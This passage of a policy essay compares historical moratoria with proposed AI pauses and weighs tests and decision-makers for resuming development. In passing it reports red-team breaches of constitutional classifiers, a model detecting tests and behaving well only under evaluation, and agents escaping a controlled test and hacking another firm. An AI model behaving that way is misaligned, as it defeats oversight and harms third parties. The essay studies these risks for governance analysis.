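Many governments and their voters also came to oppose killing whales at all, which was harder to negotiate over because no method of calculating catches could meet that objection. Morishita (2013), who works at a Japanese fisheries institute, argues in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* that whales are not endangered and that the moratorium contradicts itself. The first claim is too broad, since some species are close to extinction. It is more convincing for abundant stocks such as some minke whales, which several countries wanted to hunt.

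In 2006, members of the International Whaling Commission voted 33 to 32 for a resolution calling the moratorium "no longer necessary", according to Herro's *Another close call for the whaling moratorium*. Herro writes that overturning the moratorium would have taken two-thirds of the votes, but the convention requires three-fourths, which would have been 49 of the 65. The small majority against the moratorium therefore had no legal effect on it. If the Commission had instead adopted a moratorium that expired after ten years unless three-fourths voted to renew it, a vote like the one in 2006 would have ended it. In 2018, a majority rejected a Japanese proposal to resume commercial whaling.

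The moratorium has outlasted these attempts partly because the countries that most wanted to hunt found other ways to do it. Norway had formally objected, so the zero limits did not bind it, and it resumed hunting in 1993. Iceland left the Commission in 1992, according to Whale and Dolphin Conservation's *2013 International Whaling Commission Fact Sheet* (2013), but later rejoined. Japan hunted under scientific research permits until 2019, when it left the Commission and resumed commercial whaling.

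### Antarctic mining

Governments intended the pause on Antarctic mining to end in regulated mining, but it ended in a ban. From 1977 the governments that manage the continent under the Antarctic Treaty asked their citizens to hold off from mining while the governments negotiated a system for regulating it. They adopted one in 1988, but Australia and France turned against it the following year, and it never took effect. In 1991 the same group of governments instead adopted the Madrid Protocol, which bans all mineral activity except scientific research.

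The ban on mining in Antarctica took effect in 1998 and has no expiry date, although people often claim that it ends in 2048. Until then, the Antarctic Treaty's consultative parties, the states with voting rights, can change the protocol that contains the ban only by unanimous agreement. From 2048, Article 25 of the protocol allows any of them to request a review conference. If none does, or the conference changes nothing, the ban continues.

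Lifting the ban at such a conference would take several steps.

1. A majority of all parties must adopt the amendment, including three-quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991.
2. The amendment must include a binding legal regime for mining, with an agreed way to decide whether any mining is acceptable and on what conditions.
3. Three-quarters of the current consultative parties must ratify it, including all 26 of the original ones.

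The third step gives each of 26 governments a veto. Even if each were 99% likely to ratify, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would ratify is only 77%. But if the amendment has not taken effect within three years of its adoption, any party may give notice and leave the protocol two years later. A state that refuses to ratify can therefore keep the ban in force, but other parties may then leave the protocol.

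The second step is unusual because governments must agree on the rules that will replace the ban before they can lift it. They must decide who will judge mining and how, but they need not prove that it is harmless. No one has tested Article 25 so far. Ice, distance and cost make mining there unattractive, which makes the ban easy to keep.

### Germany's three months

On 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami that caused the Fukushima nuclear accident, German Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month moratorium. Her government suspended the longer operating lives it had granted to reactors the previous autumn, and ordered the seven oldest reactors to stay shut while experts reviewed all 17.

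The moratorium had a fixed end, after which the operators could in principle restart the plants. It set no level of safety that the plants had to reach. A commission of engineers examined how they would withstand extreme events and did not conclude that they had to close at once. A second commission, which included politicians, scholars and church leaders, weighed the wider risks and recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade.

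Germany's parliament passed the nuclear phase-out law by a large majority at the end of June 2011, though a simple majority would have been enough. The law withdrew operating rights from eight reactors and set closing dates for the other nine, the last in 2022. After a short extension during the energy crisis, the final three shut in April 2023.

Germany's nuclear moratorium expired in mid-June without being renewed, although Barnett used it as his example of a temporary pause that later gets extended. The old plants stayed off, and parliament passed a separate law. An earlier government had decided on a phase-out in 2002, and Merkel's 2010 extension of reactor lifetimes had only delayed it. The moratorium gave her government three months to return to that plan. A sunset clause could not protect the reactors because a majority in parliament wanted to close them.

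### What separates the groups

Barnett's division fits recombinant DNA, whaling and, more loosely, Antarctic mining and Germany. Gain-of-function research has been in both groups. Even the pauses that ended quickly left lasting rules, so scientists did not regain their earlier freedom.

His second group also mixes two outcomes, renunciation and abandonment by default. The German parliament voted to give up nuclear power, the Antarctic governments negotiated a ban, and the Trump administration wrote a prohibition, all of which are closer to renunciation. Only the whaling moratorium has lasted mainly because its opponents could not gather enough votes to lift it, though its members have had several chances to decide.

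| | Were replacement rules ready? | Who could lift it? | Who organised to keep it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Within months | Scientists | Few people at first | Lifted, with rules |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 | After three years | Federal officials | Mainly some scientists | Lifted, with review |
| Whaling, 1982 | Catch method yes, inspections no | Three-fourths of votes | Conservation groups and many governments | Still in place |
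| Antarctic mining, 1991 | Yes, but governments dropped them | Nearly all governments involved | Environmental groups and some governments | Still in place |
| Nuclear power, 2011 | Licensing law already existed | Simple majority | A large anti-nuclear movement | Phase-out |
| Gain-of-function, 2025 | Yes, due the next day | White House | Political critics of the research after COVID-19 | Part ban, part review |

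Having replacement rules ready seems to help, since both pauses that people lifted ended with new rules, but it is clearly not enough. Governments had a finished mining regime in 1988, a catch procedure in 1994 and a gain-of-function policy in 2025, and none of these kept a ban from starting or continuing. In 1975 and 2017, agreeing on the rules also settled whether work could resume, but Whaling Commission members could accept the catch procedure and still refuse to lift the moratorium.

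The recombinant DNA pause was easy to end because the experts were a small community and also made the decision. The whaling scientists finished their task too, but governments voted on whether to lift the moratorium. In Germany, the engineers' findings mattered less than the political mood. Expertise alone therefore explains little about how moratoria end, and the Cambridge residents' decision shows that an outside panel does not always keep a ban.

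A high voting threshold can keep a ban in place after support for it has fallen, as it did in 2006, but it cannot explain why people wanted the ban. Two of the four lasting restrictions needed no special majority. Germany's parliament used an ordinary vote, and the White House needed no vote.

Organised support for keeping the restriction best matches the outcomes. In all four cases where a restriction at least partly hardened, a movement, a group of governments or a political coalition wanted more than better safety rules. Recombinant DNA had fewer such opponents in 1975, and many of the scientists who worried about it also wanted to use it. But anyone who fills in that column already knows how the cases ended, and winning movements are easier to remember than losing ones. The strength of those who want the restriction lifted matters too. Nobody was making money from Antarctic minerals,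 and few countries still depended on whaling.

### How much six cases can show

Six cases are too few to establish which of these factors matters. A factor unrelated to the outcomes, with a 50% chance of matching each one, would still match at least five of the six about 11% of the time. Someone who tried four such factors and allowed one exception for each would have a 37% chance of finding at least one that seemed to explain the outcomes. The cases are also not independent, since two concern the same research in the same country.

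Famous moratoria are also not a fair sample. Writers remember Asilomar because it went smoothly and whaling because the dispute never ended, but they rarely cite moratoria that lapsed without anyone noticing. Counting how many famous moratoria became permanent bans therefore gives no useful estimate of the probability that an AI pause would do the same, and it lends little support to Barnett's range of 10% to 50%.

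AI also differs from all six cases, and some of the differences favor resuming while others favor a longer pause. Companies and governments have much stronger reasons to resume AI development than anyone had to mine Antarctica, which makes a permanent ban less likely. But biologists in 1975 could contain a dangerous organism in a laboratory and test their precautions on weaker ones first. If developers cannot do something similar with superintelligence, its opponents will have a better argument for extending the pause than the opponents of recombinant DNA had. Cheating would also matter more, because a country that secretly built superintelligence might make other countries less safe, whereas Norway's whaling hardly affected their safety.

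One clear case is enough to support some narrower lessons. The whaling moratorium shows that a review date does not force a decision, and that meeting a scientific test does not end a ban if a minority can still block the vote. Trump's order shows that officials can miss a deadline for writing new rules without consequence. A drafter who wants an AI pause to end once certain conditions are met would have to specify who confirms that they have been met, and what happens to the pause if that person or body stays silent.

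## What would show that development can safely resume

The best-known conditions for ending a ban on superintelligence come from the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want superintelligence development prohibited until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". They also require strong support from the public, which the Statement calls "buy-in". The Future of Life Institute dates the text to September 2025, launched it publicly that October, and listed 134,015 signatures by mid-2026. Hardin (2026) gives the full text for the institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

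The two conditions are a minimum. The sentence doesn't require the prohibition to end once both hold, so somebody would still have to lift it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, told the institute that this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. That may be his intention, but a law with this wording would work as a ban until both conditions held.

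### Consensus and buy-in

The Statement gives no number for "broad" and does not specify which scientists count. Suppose 90% of experts expect a project to be safe and the other 10% think it will probably kill everyone. Most people would call that a broad consensus, but a government that gave every expert equal weight would still have to estimate the chance of extinction at 5% or more. No such consensus exists yet. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

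The words "will be done" also make the condition harder to meet. Scientists would have to agree both that a safe method exists and that the particular company building superintelligence would follow it, which they might doubt if the company were racing a rival.

Public buy-in is easier to measure, but the result depends heavily on the question. In September 2026, 68% of likely voters supported and 25% opposed the Sanders and Casar bill, which would pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The same month, Politico found that 48% of Americans favoured pausing more advanced models and 31% favoured continuing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The more drastic proposal had 20 points more support, a gap too large for sampling error to plausibly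 explain. But the pollsters asked different questions of different groups, and the bill came with a promise of clear rules.

The public looks more moderate in other polls from 2026. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* found that most of 1,007 likely voters preferred measures for safe deployment to either an outright ban or no regulation.

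In the Future of Life Institute's poll *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of 2,000 adults thought that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. Hardin leaves out "never" and describes the whole 64% as wanting to wait for scientific agreement on safety, but no safety research would satisfy the people who answered "never". For expert-level AI, a less powerful category, the institute reported the two answers separately: 40% wanted to wait and 17% wanted nobody ever to build it.

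All these pollsters asked Americans whether to stop or slow down. Nobody knows how people would answer a question about resuming after ten years of safety research, and Finke notes that most countries have little polling on limits to AI. Someone who wanted a particular answer could commission several polls and publish only the one that gave it. Drafters could prevent this by fixing the question, the countries and the required majority when the pause begins, though the question might be out of date by 2040. They could also call for a referendum or a vote in parliament, which the Statement neither requires nor rules out.

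PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, has stricter conditions. It wants to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and "keep them under democratic control". An international agency would approve large training runs only if their "safety can be guaranteed". PauseAI accepts that alignment may be unsolvable, and in that case would never allow such training.

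Democratic control differs from public buy-in. Voters could approve a superintelligence that a single company controls, which would meet the Statement's requirement but not PauseAI's. Democratic control also has to last after the system exists, so a vote beforehand cannot establish it. PauseAI acknowledges more openly than most that the pause might never end, but it doesn't specify when its rule for that case would apply. Unless somebody proves that alignment is impossible, researchers cannot tell whether the problem is unsolvable or they have not solved it yet.

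### Finke's four criteria

Finke proposes four properties of a good relaxation condition, a stated condition that loosens a restriction by one step once someone meets it.

- *Accuracy*: the condition captures whether people have dealt with the risks, even when companies or opponents try to manipulate it.
- *Verifiability*: everyone can tell when someone has met the condition, and all signatories trust the evidence.
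- *Preservation of sovereignty*: a government that changes its mind about AI keeps a plausible way out.
- *Precedent*: earlier agreements have used a similar condition successfully.

He then grades seven kinds of condition.

| Kind of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
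| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Conditions set later | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, for example with job losses or cyberattacks. It is the only kind of condition graded high for accuracy, but its verifiability is graded "medium", so no kind is high on both. It is easy to verify that five years have passed, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safer. A known end date might even add to the danger, because developers can prepare a larger training run for the day after the restriction lapses. Progress in safety research bears directly on the risk, but governments would have to agree on how much is enough.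 Finke calls this an open problem, so "medium" seems generous.

The choice between a fixed time limit and a research goal, progress in preparedness, depends on how much accuracy matters. Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. If high, medium and low grades earn three, two and one points, and the criteria are weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1 in his order, progress in preparedness scores 23 out of 30 and a time limit scores 19. With equal weights, the time limit scores 9 and progress in preparedness scores 8. The scoring is invented and the grades are one researcher's judgement, but governments that care mainly about a clear, familiar rule will be drawn to a time limit.

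Finke's ranking assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If the signatories were less afraid, they would care more about verifiability, sovereignty and precedent.

### Six candidate tests

#### Expert consensus

Governments could appoint a council of AI safety experts and loosen the restrictions when the council approves. The MIRI agreement lists consensus on alignment methods among its exit conditions. In one version that Finke considers, the council would estimate the probability of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. The sensible rule would be to end the agreement once it no longer lowered that probability much. Finke's text reverses the comparison, so the rule as written would end the agreement when it was lowering the probability the most.

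He expects that a survey of Chinese and American experts would currently produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority. Governments could influence the council's answer by choosing its members, and companies could do so by hiring or funding them. If approval had to be nearly unanimous, a few members who opposed AI for other reasons could block it for as long as they sat on the council. Narrower questions would leave less room for such influence and obstruction. Finke suggests a list of technical problems like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, but somebody would have to show that solving them is enough for development to resume safely.

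#### Mathematical guarantees

A proof could show that an AI system always meets a stated safety requirement, or put an upper bound on the probability that it fails to. Finke describes a 2023 plan by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro in which researchers would extract the algorithm from a trained network and attach a proof that a computer can check. Rival governments could then check the proof themselves without having to trust each other. Finke says many developers treat provably safe AI as out of reach.

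A proof covers only the written requirement. A developer might prove that a system never sends data out of its building, but the system could still persuade an employee to carry the data out. A developer could also prove the safety of a system too limited to be useful, so Finke would require the proven systems to deliver a significant fraction of the economic benefit of unrestricted ones. Nobody has a complete formal definition of harm, so someone who wanted to prolong the pause could respond to every proof by demanding a broader requirement.

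#### Resistance to adversarial testing

Developers already pay people to try to make their models misbehave, which is called red-teaming. Finke's example is the 2025 work on constitutional classifiers, filters that screen what users ask an AI model and what it answers. In 3,000 hours of testing, no tester got harmful output on all ten test questions, though testers often succeeded on some. When the developers held a public challenge, several people got harmful output on all ten within five days.

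The same defences therefore looked strong or weak depending on who attacked them and how. A developer who wanted to resume could seek a pass by hiring inexperienced testers and stopping early, while an opponent could seek a failure by insisting on unlimited time or counting trivial outputs. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-teamers usually stop once harmful content appears and rarely compare it with what a person could achieve by searching the web. Test results can therefore overstate a model's danger as well as understate it.

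A capable system might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over. If a dangerous system would pass 90% of the time and a safe one 99%, a pass would raise the probability that the system is safe from 50% to only about 52%.

#### Interpretability

Many interpretability researchers hope to list all the "features", or distinct concepts, that an AI model uses to produce its output, and to use that list to explain the output. One condition for resuming development could be a capable model whose outputs people can explain in this way. Such an explanation could reveal a hidden aim that the model never acted on during testing.

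In 2026 Finke found no agreed, precise version of the idea that could serve as a condition. People would dispute how complete the list of features has to be. If the features accounted for 99% of a model's computation, a developer could call it explained, and an opponent could reply that the dangerous part might be in the remaining 1%. A developer could also give vague features reassuring names, and outsiders would need access to the model to notice.

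#### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can combine the results of all the other tests. OpenAI is among those calling for safety cases. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that a convincing safety case no longer shows that its writers understand the system. People used to need that understanding to write one, but developers under time pressure can now have an AI write something that merely looks coherent.

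Barrett and colleagues want whoever approves a system to show that they personally understand the safety argument. That person would have to explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it, revise it, and state what they do not understand. The researchers applied the method to a fictional robot company that uses an AI coding agent and to the argument that building superintelligence would kill everyone. They designed tests of understanding for decision-makers but have not yet tried them on anyone.

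The developer usually writes the safety case and owns the evidence, so it can leave out awkward results, while a hostile reviewer can always raise one more objection. The safety policies that companies publish today are far from a test for resuming. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In its policy, Meta committed to stop developing a model if it reached a critical level of risk that the company could not reduce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) praises Meta's process for pausing but finds no plan for withdrawing a model already in use. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) argues that the policies of five leading developers fall below what mature fields expect, even though a failure in those fields could not cause human extinction. Finke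 wants companies to turn such policies into conditions that would be sufficient for resuming.

#### Absence of incidents

People would probably keep using existing AI systems during a pause, so governments could count how often these systems cause harm. Finke cites a database that lists 370 incidents in 2025, including 211 attributed to malicious actors. That leaves 159 with other or unknown causes.

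Finke notes that someone who wanted to keep the pause could deliberately cause incidents. Companies could also conceal incidents or blame the user in order to end the pause, and it is often unclear whether the system, its user or its maker is at fault. Some incidents go unnoticed for a time even when no one hides them. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company, and neither company had known at first. Most importantly, a good record with today's models is weak evidence about the much more capable models that a pause holds back.

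### How much a clean record can prove

Suppose developers run *n* independent trials of a system and it never fails. If it fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often use a 95% upper bound on *p*, the failure rate at which *n* trials would all succeed only 5% of the time.

1. Set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms: *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
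3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Developers therefore need about 30,000 clean trials to support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, and 3 million to support one below 1 in a million. If the system fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and they need about 47,000 trials in total to support the 1 in 10,000 rate.

Even a very low failure rate can mean many failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues point out that a model that is 99.9% reliable fails 1,000 times in a million queries, compared with 10 times for one that is 99.999% reliable. They argue that measuring such rare failures takes a prohibitively large number of trials. Running 30,000 trials is practical for short questions. If each trial took an AI agent a full day, one copy would need 82 years to run them all, but a thousand copies could finish in a month.

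DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains that developers can sometimes run fewer trials by concentrating on hard cases and correcting for how rare they are. If a system fails only in the hardest 1% of situations, 300 clean trials in those situations support the same bound on its overall failure rate as 30,000 ordinary ones. But developers would have to know in advance where the failures are, and with superintelligence, people worry most about failures that nobody has thought of.

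The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 30,000 trials are really 300 scenarios with 100 slight variations each, and the model reacts the same way to every variation of a scenario, they count as only 300 trials and the bound rises to 1 in 100. The formula gives no valid bound if the system detects tests and behaves differently in them.

However many trials developers run, the bound applies only to systems and situations like those they tested. Resuming development means building something more capable, and Scher and colleagues write that researchers have no reliable way to predict when an AI will develop dangerous abilities. Safe trials of earlier systems therefore would not show that the new one is safe. Developers also cannot run 30,000 trials in which each failure might kill everyone. They would have to test the system in confinement or study lesser failures instead,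 and then argue that the results carry over.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) finds a similar limit in actual safety tests. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, compared eight collections of tests with the rates of harm they would need to detect. The collections were large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. For common harms, a clean result from even a modest test can be stronger evidence than a single failure. A clean record is therefore useful evidence about ordinary misbehaviour, but weakest for the catastrophic harms that motivate a pause.

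### Proof or acceptable risk

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, objected to the Statement because he read it as a ban "until proven safe". He wrote that he would have kept silent if it had simply said that people should never build superintelligence, but he could not see how existing research could continue if proof were required. The blogger thezvi quotes the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* and replies that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe. He thinks people can only reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most things, because not building it also has large downsides.

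The word "proven" is in the Future of Life Institute's poll but not in the Statement, which requires only a consensus among scientists. Ball's objection applies better to PauseAI, which demands a guarantee. If regulators took that demand literally, every request to resume would very probably fail, and development would be abandoned by default, without anyone having decided to end it. In 2023 Barnett expected such a pause to become permanent, and the tests available in 2026 give little reason to disagree. Of the six tests, only a mathematical proof could provide a guarantee, and only for the requirement it covers.

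Requiring public buy-in could also keep a pause in place after scientists were satisfied. A commenter on thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the Statement's two conditions. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because few scientists thought mobile phones might kill everyone. But drafters who want the pause to end eventually should say how much public support is enough.

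A weaker standard would have to set an acceptable probability of catastrophe. Experiments can't determine that number, because it depends on how much danger people will accept for the benefits. None of the six tests can measure the probability of catastrophe directly either, so regulators would have to combine several. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous system 20% of the time. If they miss independently, a dangerous system will pass all three only 0.8% of the time. But if one kind of deception defeats them all, the figure could be as high as 20%. Stricter testing also delays safe systems. If each test independently rejects a safe system 20% of the time, only 51% of safe systems will pass all three.

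Such a standard is still defensible, since regulators already license aircraft on similar terms. But Barrett and colleagues stress that aviation needs much more evidence than everyday products do, and aviation regulators have decades of accidents to learn from. Any estimate of the probability of catastrophe from superintelligence would still depend heavily on the judgement of the people making it, and a government that distrusts them could reasonably refuse to resume.

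## Who would have the authority to end a pause

Whatever the test for ending a pause, somebody has to judge the evidence, and somebody needs the legal power to act on that judgement. These need not be the same people, as the whaling moratorium showed.

### Six possible deciders

| | What it knows | Whom it answers to | How it could be captured | How it could deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that signed | Intelligence about rivals, less about the technology | Voters or a ruling party | Lobbying by companies or the military | One state withholds consent |
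| Expert council | Most about alignment in general | Whoever appoints it | Choice of members, industry funding | Experts read the same evidence differently |
| New international body | Results of its own inspections | Member states | Powerful members choose its head | Members veto its proposals |
| National safety institutes | Results of tests on actual models | Their own governments | Ministers change the mission or the staff | Institutes reach different verdicts |
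| Developers | Most about their own models | Owners and investors | Their own profits already favour resuming | One company refuses to wait, or to resume on shared terms |
| Public, by vote | What experts, campaigns and the press report | Nobody | Money, or a slanted question | Countries vote differently |

Developers know their own models best, but they also have the most to gain from resuming. Most voters have no such stake, but they would depend on other people's accounts of the evidence. The drafters of a pause could divide the authority to end it, as the Statement on Superintelligence implies, by requiring experts to certify a system and voters or parliaments to then consent. Requiring both makes a reckless decision less likely, but it also lets either group prolong the pause indefinitely by withholding approval.

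A new international body might develop an interest in prolonging the pause. If its only task were to run the pause, the staff who knew most about whether the pause was still needed would lose their jobs when it ended. They would have less reason to prolong it if the body also had lasting work, such as inspecting what developers built afterwards.

Political leaders may also have a personal stake. A commenter on Raemon's *Shut It Down vs Controlled Takeoff*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, pointed out that most people with power in government are over 50. Many of them would probably die of natural causes during a long pause, but a superintelligence might find treatments that kept them alive. The commenter thought such people were all too likely to accept a 20% or greater chance of extinction in exchange. Another commenter replied that most people would refuse even a 5% risk of destroying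 the world in exchange for better lives for themselves and their children.

Nobody has good evidence of what leaders would do. The argument also works only if they believe in radical life extension, which a third commenter thought many people dismiss as science fiction. But if the worry is even partly right, leaders should have to explain their decision in public, because few could defend such a trade there.

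### Two governments and a technical body

The MIRI agreement gives the decision to states, and in practice to two of them. Scher and colleagues wrote it as a full legal text with fifteen articles, so it is possible to trace who could change what. It divides AI training into bands:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the training in writing, at the site, before it starts. Developers may use only techniques on an approved list.
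- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model without a special exception.
- If a model existed before the agreement, nobody may train it further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower threshold after about a week of continuous use and the cap after two years. Some developers had already used more computation than the cap allows. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the cap.

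An Executive Council governs the agreement and can act only by consensus. Its first members are the United States and China, and MIRI writes that they may "perhaps ultimately" be its only members. The Coalition Technical Body, which is under the council, tracks chips, oversees training and proposes changes to the limits. The council appoints the body's Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall that person at any time.

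| Change | Who makes it | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency change to a threshold | The Director-General, alone, for 30 days | The change lapses |
| Ordinary change to a threshold | The technical body, subject to a veto | The old threshold stays |
| Exception for one kind of training | The technical body, subject to a veto | No exception |
| Amendment to the agreement | The council, by consensus | The agreement stays as it is |

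The Director-General can make an emergency change only where inaction would pose a security risk, so in practice this is a power to tighten the limits. Such a change is temporary, as under a sunset clause, although the halt as a whole is an open-ended ban. Either government can therefore stop the other from loosening the rules, and can also prevent any tightening from lasting more than a month.

Raising the cap step by step would not legalise superintelligence, because Article I bans it outright. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A perfectly aligned superintelligence would presumably have that capability too, even if it never used it. So even if researchers solved alignment completely, the ban would apply until the council amended Article I.

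Other members can recommend amendments, but the council does not have to adopt them. An amendment takes effect as soon as the council agrees on it. Every three years, all members can attend a review conference that assesses how the agreement is working but cannot change it. Scher and colleagues keep the number of deciders small so that the agreement can adapt quickly. As a result, two governments could end the pause for everyone, and either of them could keep it going even if every other member wanted it to end.

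#### What a second signature is worth

Requiring both signatures protects especially well against mistakenly approving a dangerous system. Suppose a government reviews the pause every year and has a 10% chance of making this mistake each time.

1. If it decides alone, the chance that it makes this mistake at least once in twenty years is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.
2. If two governments must both make the mistake in the same year, and they err independently, the yearly chance falls to 1%.
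3. Over twenty years that adds up to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%.

The delay this causes for a safe system may be small. If each government has an 80% chance of recognising at any one review that a system is safe, there is a 95% chance that both will approve it at the same review within the first three. The 80% figure is invented, and shared mistakes would weaken the protection. The calculation also assumes that both governments are judging safety. A government that refuses because its rival would benefit more from resuming will probably keep refusing at each year's review.

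#### Leaving does not permit resuming

The agreement has no end date. A member may withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice and spend that time giving up the means to build superintelligence. It must disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or move them to a place abroad that the council approves. After it leaves, other members may still take "Protective Actions" if they have credible evidence that it is working toward superintelligence. These can include sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

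Most countries, then, could not lawfully restart development by withdrawing. These terms are much less certain to hold the United States or China. The withdrawal article does not suspend a council member's veto during its 12 months' notice, so a departing superpower could refuse every arrangement for its own chips. The other superpower would then have to let it leave or threaten force against a nuclear-armed state. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They suggest stronger options for governments that want them, such as switches that would let each superpower permanently shut off the other's chips.

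#### Conditions that bind nobody

In the explanation that accompanies the agreement, Scher and colleagues write that the conditions for lifting restrictions "may include" the following:

- a strong field of alignment research, with a record of solving such problems that goes back years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology
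- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution.

World leaders might add other conditions, such as a solution to mass unemployment or to the concentration of power. But none of the conditions appear in the articles on amendment or duration, so the council could lift or keep the halt whether or not they are met.

The last condition is also partly circular. A project to build superintelligence would need to train models above the cap, so somebody would have to relax the rules first. The technical body could perhaps grant the project an exception, but that exception would then be the real decision to resume.

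Scher and colleagues present the agreement as one way to implement the Statement on Superintelligence, but their conditions leave out the public buy-in that the Statement requires. American voters could influence their government's position through elections, but people in China, and in every country without a seat on the council, would have much less say.

### Does the agreement have an exit plan?

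Two people argued about this on LessWrong after MIRI published the agreement. The agreement's defender was probably Raemon, since the exchange continues an earlier post by Raemon that compared a global shutdown with a "controlled takeoff". In a controlled takeoff, developers continue slowly and use AI systems that people can still control to do alignment research. The critic, whom others in the discussion called Thomas, was probably Thomas Larsen, who posts on LessWrong for the AI Futures Project. His group recommends a version of controlled takeoff in AI 2040.

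Raemon disputed that the agreement lacks an exit plan and that Thomas's side had a better one. The agreement creates a governing body that can change the rules and could make a judgement once people started producing credible safety cases. Raemon thought anything more specific would be guesswork today, and that better-informed people should decide later.

Thomas replied that if the governing body started approving development on the strength of safety cases, the world would be more or less back in the regime he recommended. His main complaint was that the agreement would slow the research needed to produce those safety cases. Besides time, alignment researchers need computing power, money, talent, and capable models to study and to use as assistants. He thought a safety case could rest on control, meaning measures that prevent an AI from doing serious damage even if it is misaligned. Because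 the agreement would hold such work back, he thought it fair to say that MIRI had no good exit plan.

Scher and colleagues doubt that AI can safely do this research. Early systems might be too weak to solve the hard problems, and systems strong enough to solve them would be more dangerous. Early systems might also be neither aligned nor controllable. The disagreement is largely about whether an AI can be capable enough to help with the hardest alignment problems while people can still contain it. If it can, a halt below that level of ability gives up the best tool for ending the halt. If it can't, Thomas's approach would lead developers to build the uncontainable AI they are trying to prevent.

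Another participant suggested a way to reconcile the two. Safety researchers who needed more computing power could apply to the governing body, which would ask independent researchers whether the request was justified. The agreement partly allows for this, because the technical body may permit training above the cap for safety evaluations. But the United States or China could veto each exception, and either might suspect that the other's safety project was a cover for building something stronger. The agreement also restricts research into methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, and alignment researchers sometimes need to work with those methods.

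Raemon is right that the agreement contains a lawful way out of the pause, but it does little to help anyone reach it. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical scenario with six stages. In the fifth, "the world directs capacity toward" alignment and the other problems that stand in the way of safe superintelligence, and in the sixth it applies the solutions. They don't say who would fund the research, run it or decide that the fifth stage is over. In MIRI's summary of the fifteen articles, the only research the technical body leads is on better ways to verify how people use chips.

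This gap would matter less if the halt could be relied on to last until researchers were ready. A commenter on *Shut It Down vs Controlled Takeoff* feared it might end after some years, for example because an election or a death changed a country's leadership. Developers could then rush through the remaining steps, with about as much risk as if there had been no shutdown.

### Leaving it to developers or safety institutes

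In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett start with AI companies instead of governments. They propose that when one company makes a dangerous discovery, the others stop as well.

1. Developers, or outside evaluators, test advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
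4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume once they have reached certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pause, which differ in who would in practice make the final decision to resume. In the voluntary version, only public pressure holds developers to a pause, so each can resume when it likes. In the second, developers agree in advance on when they will all pause. In the third, they hire a single auditor to test everyone's models, which would make it harder for a company to pass its own. In the strictest version, the law requires tests and pauses, and the power to permit a restart would naturally go to a regulator.

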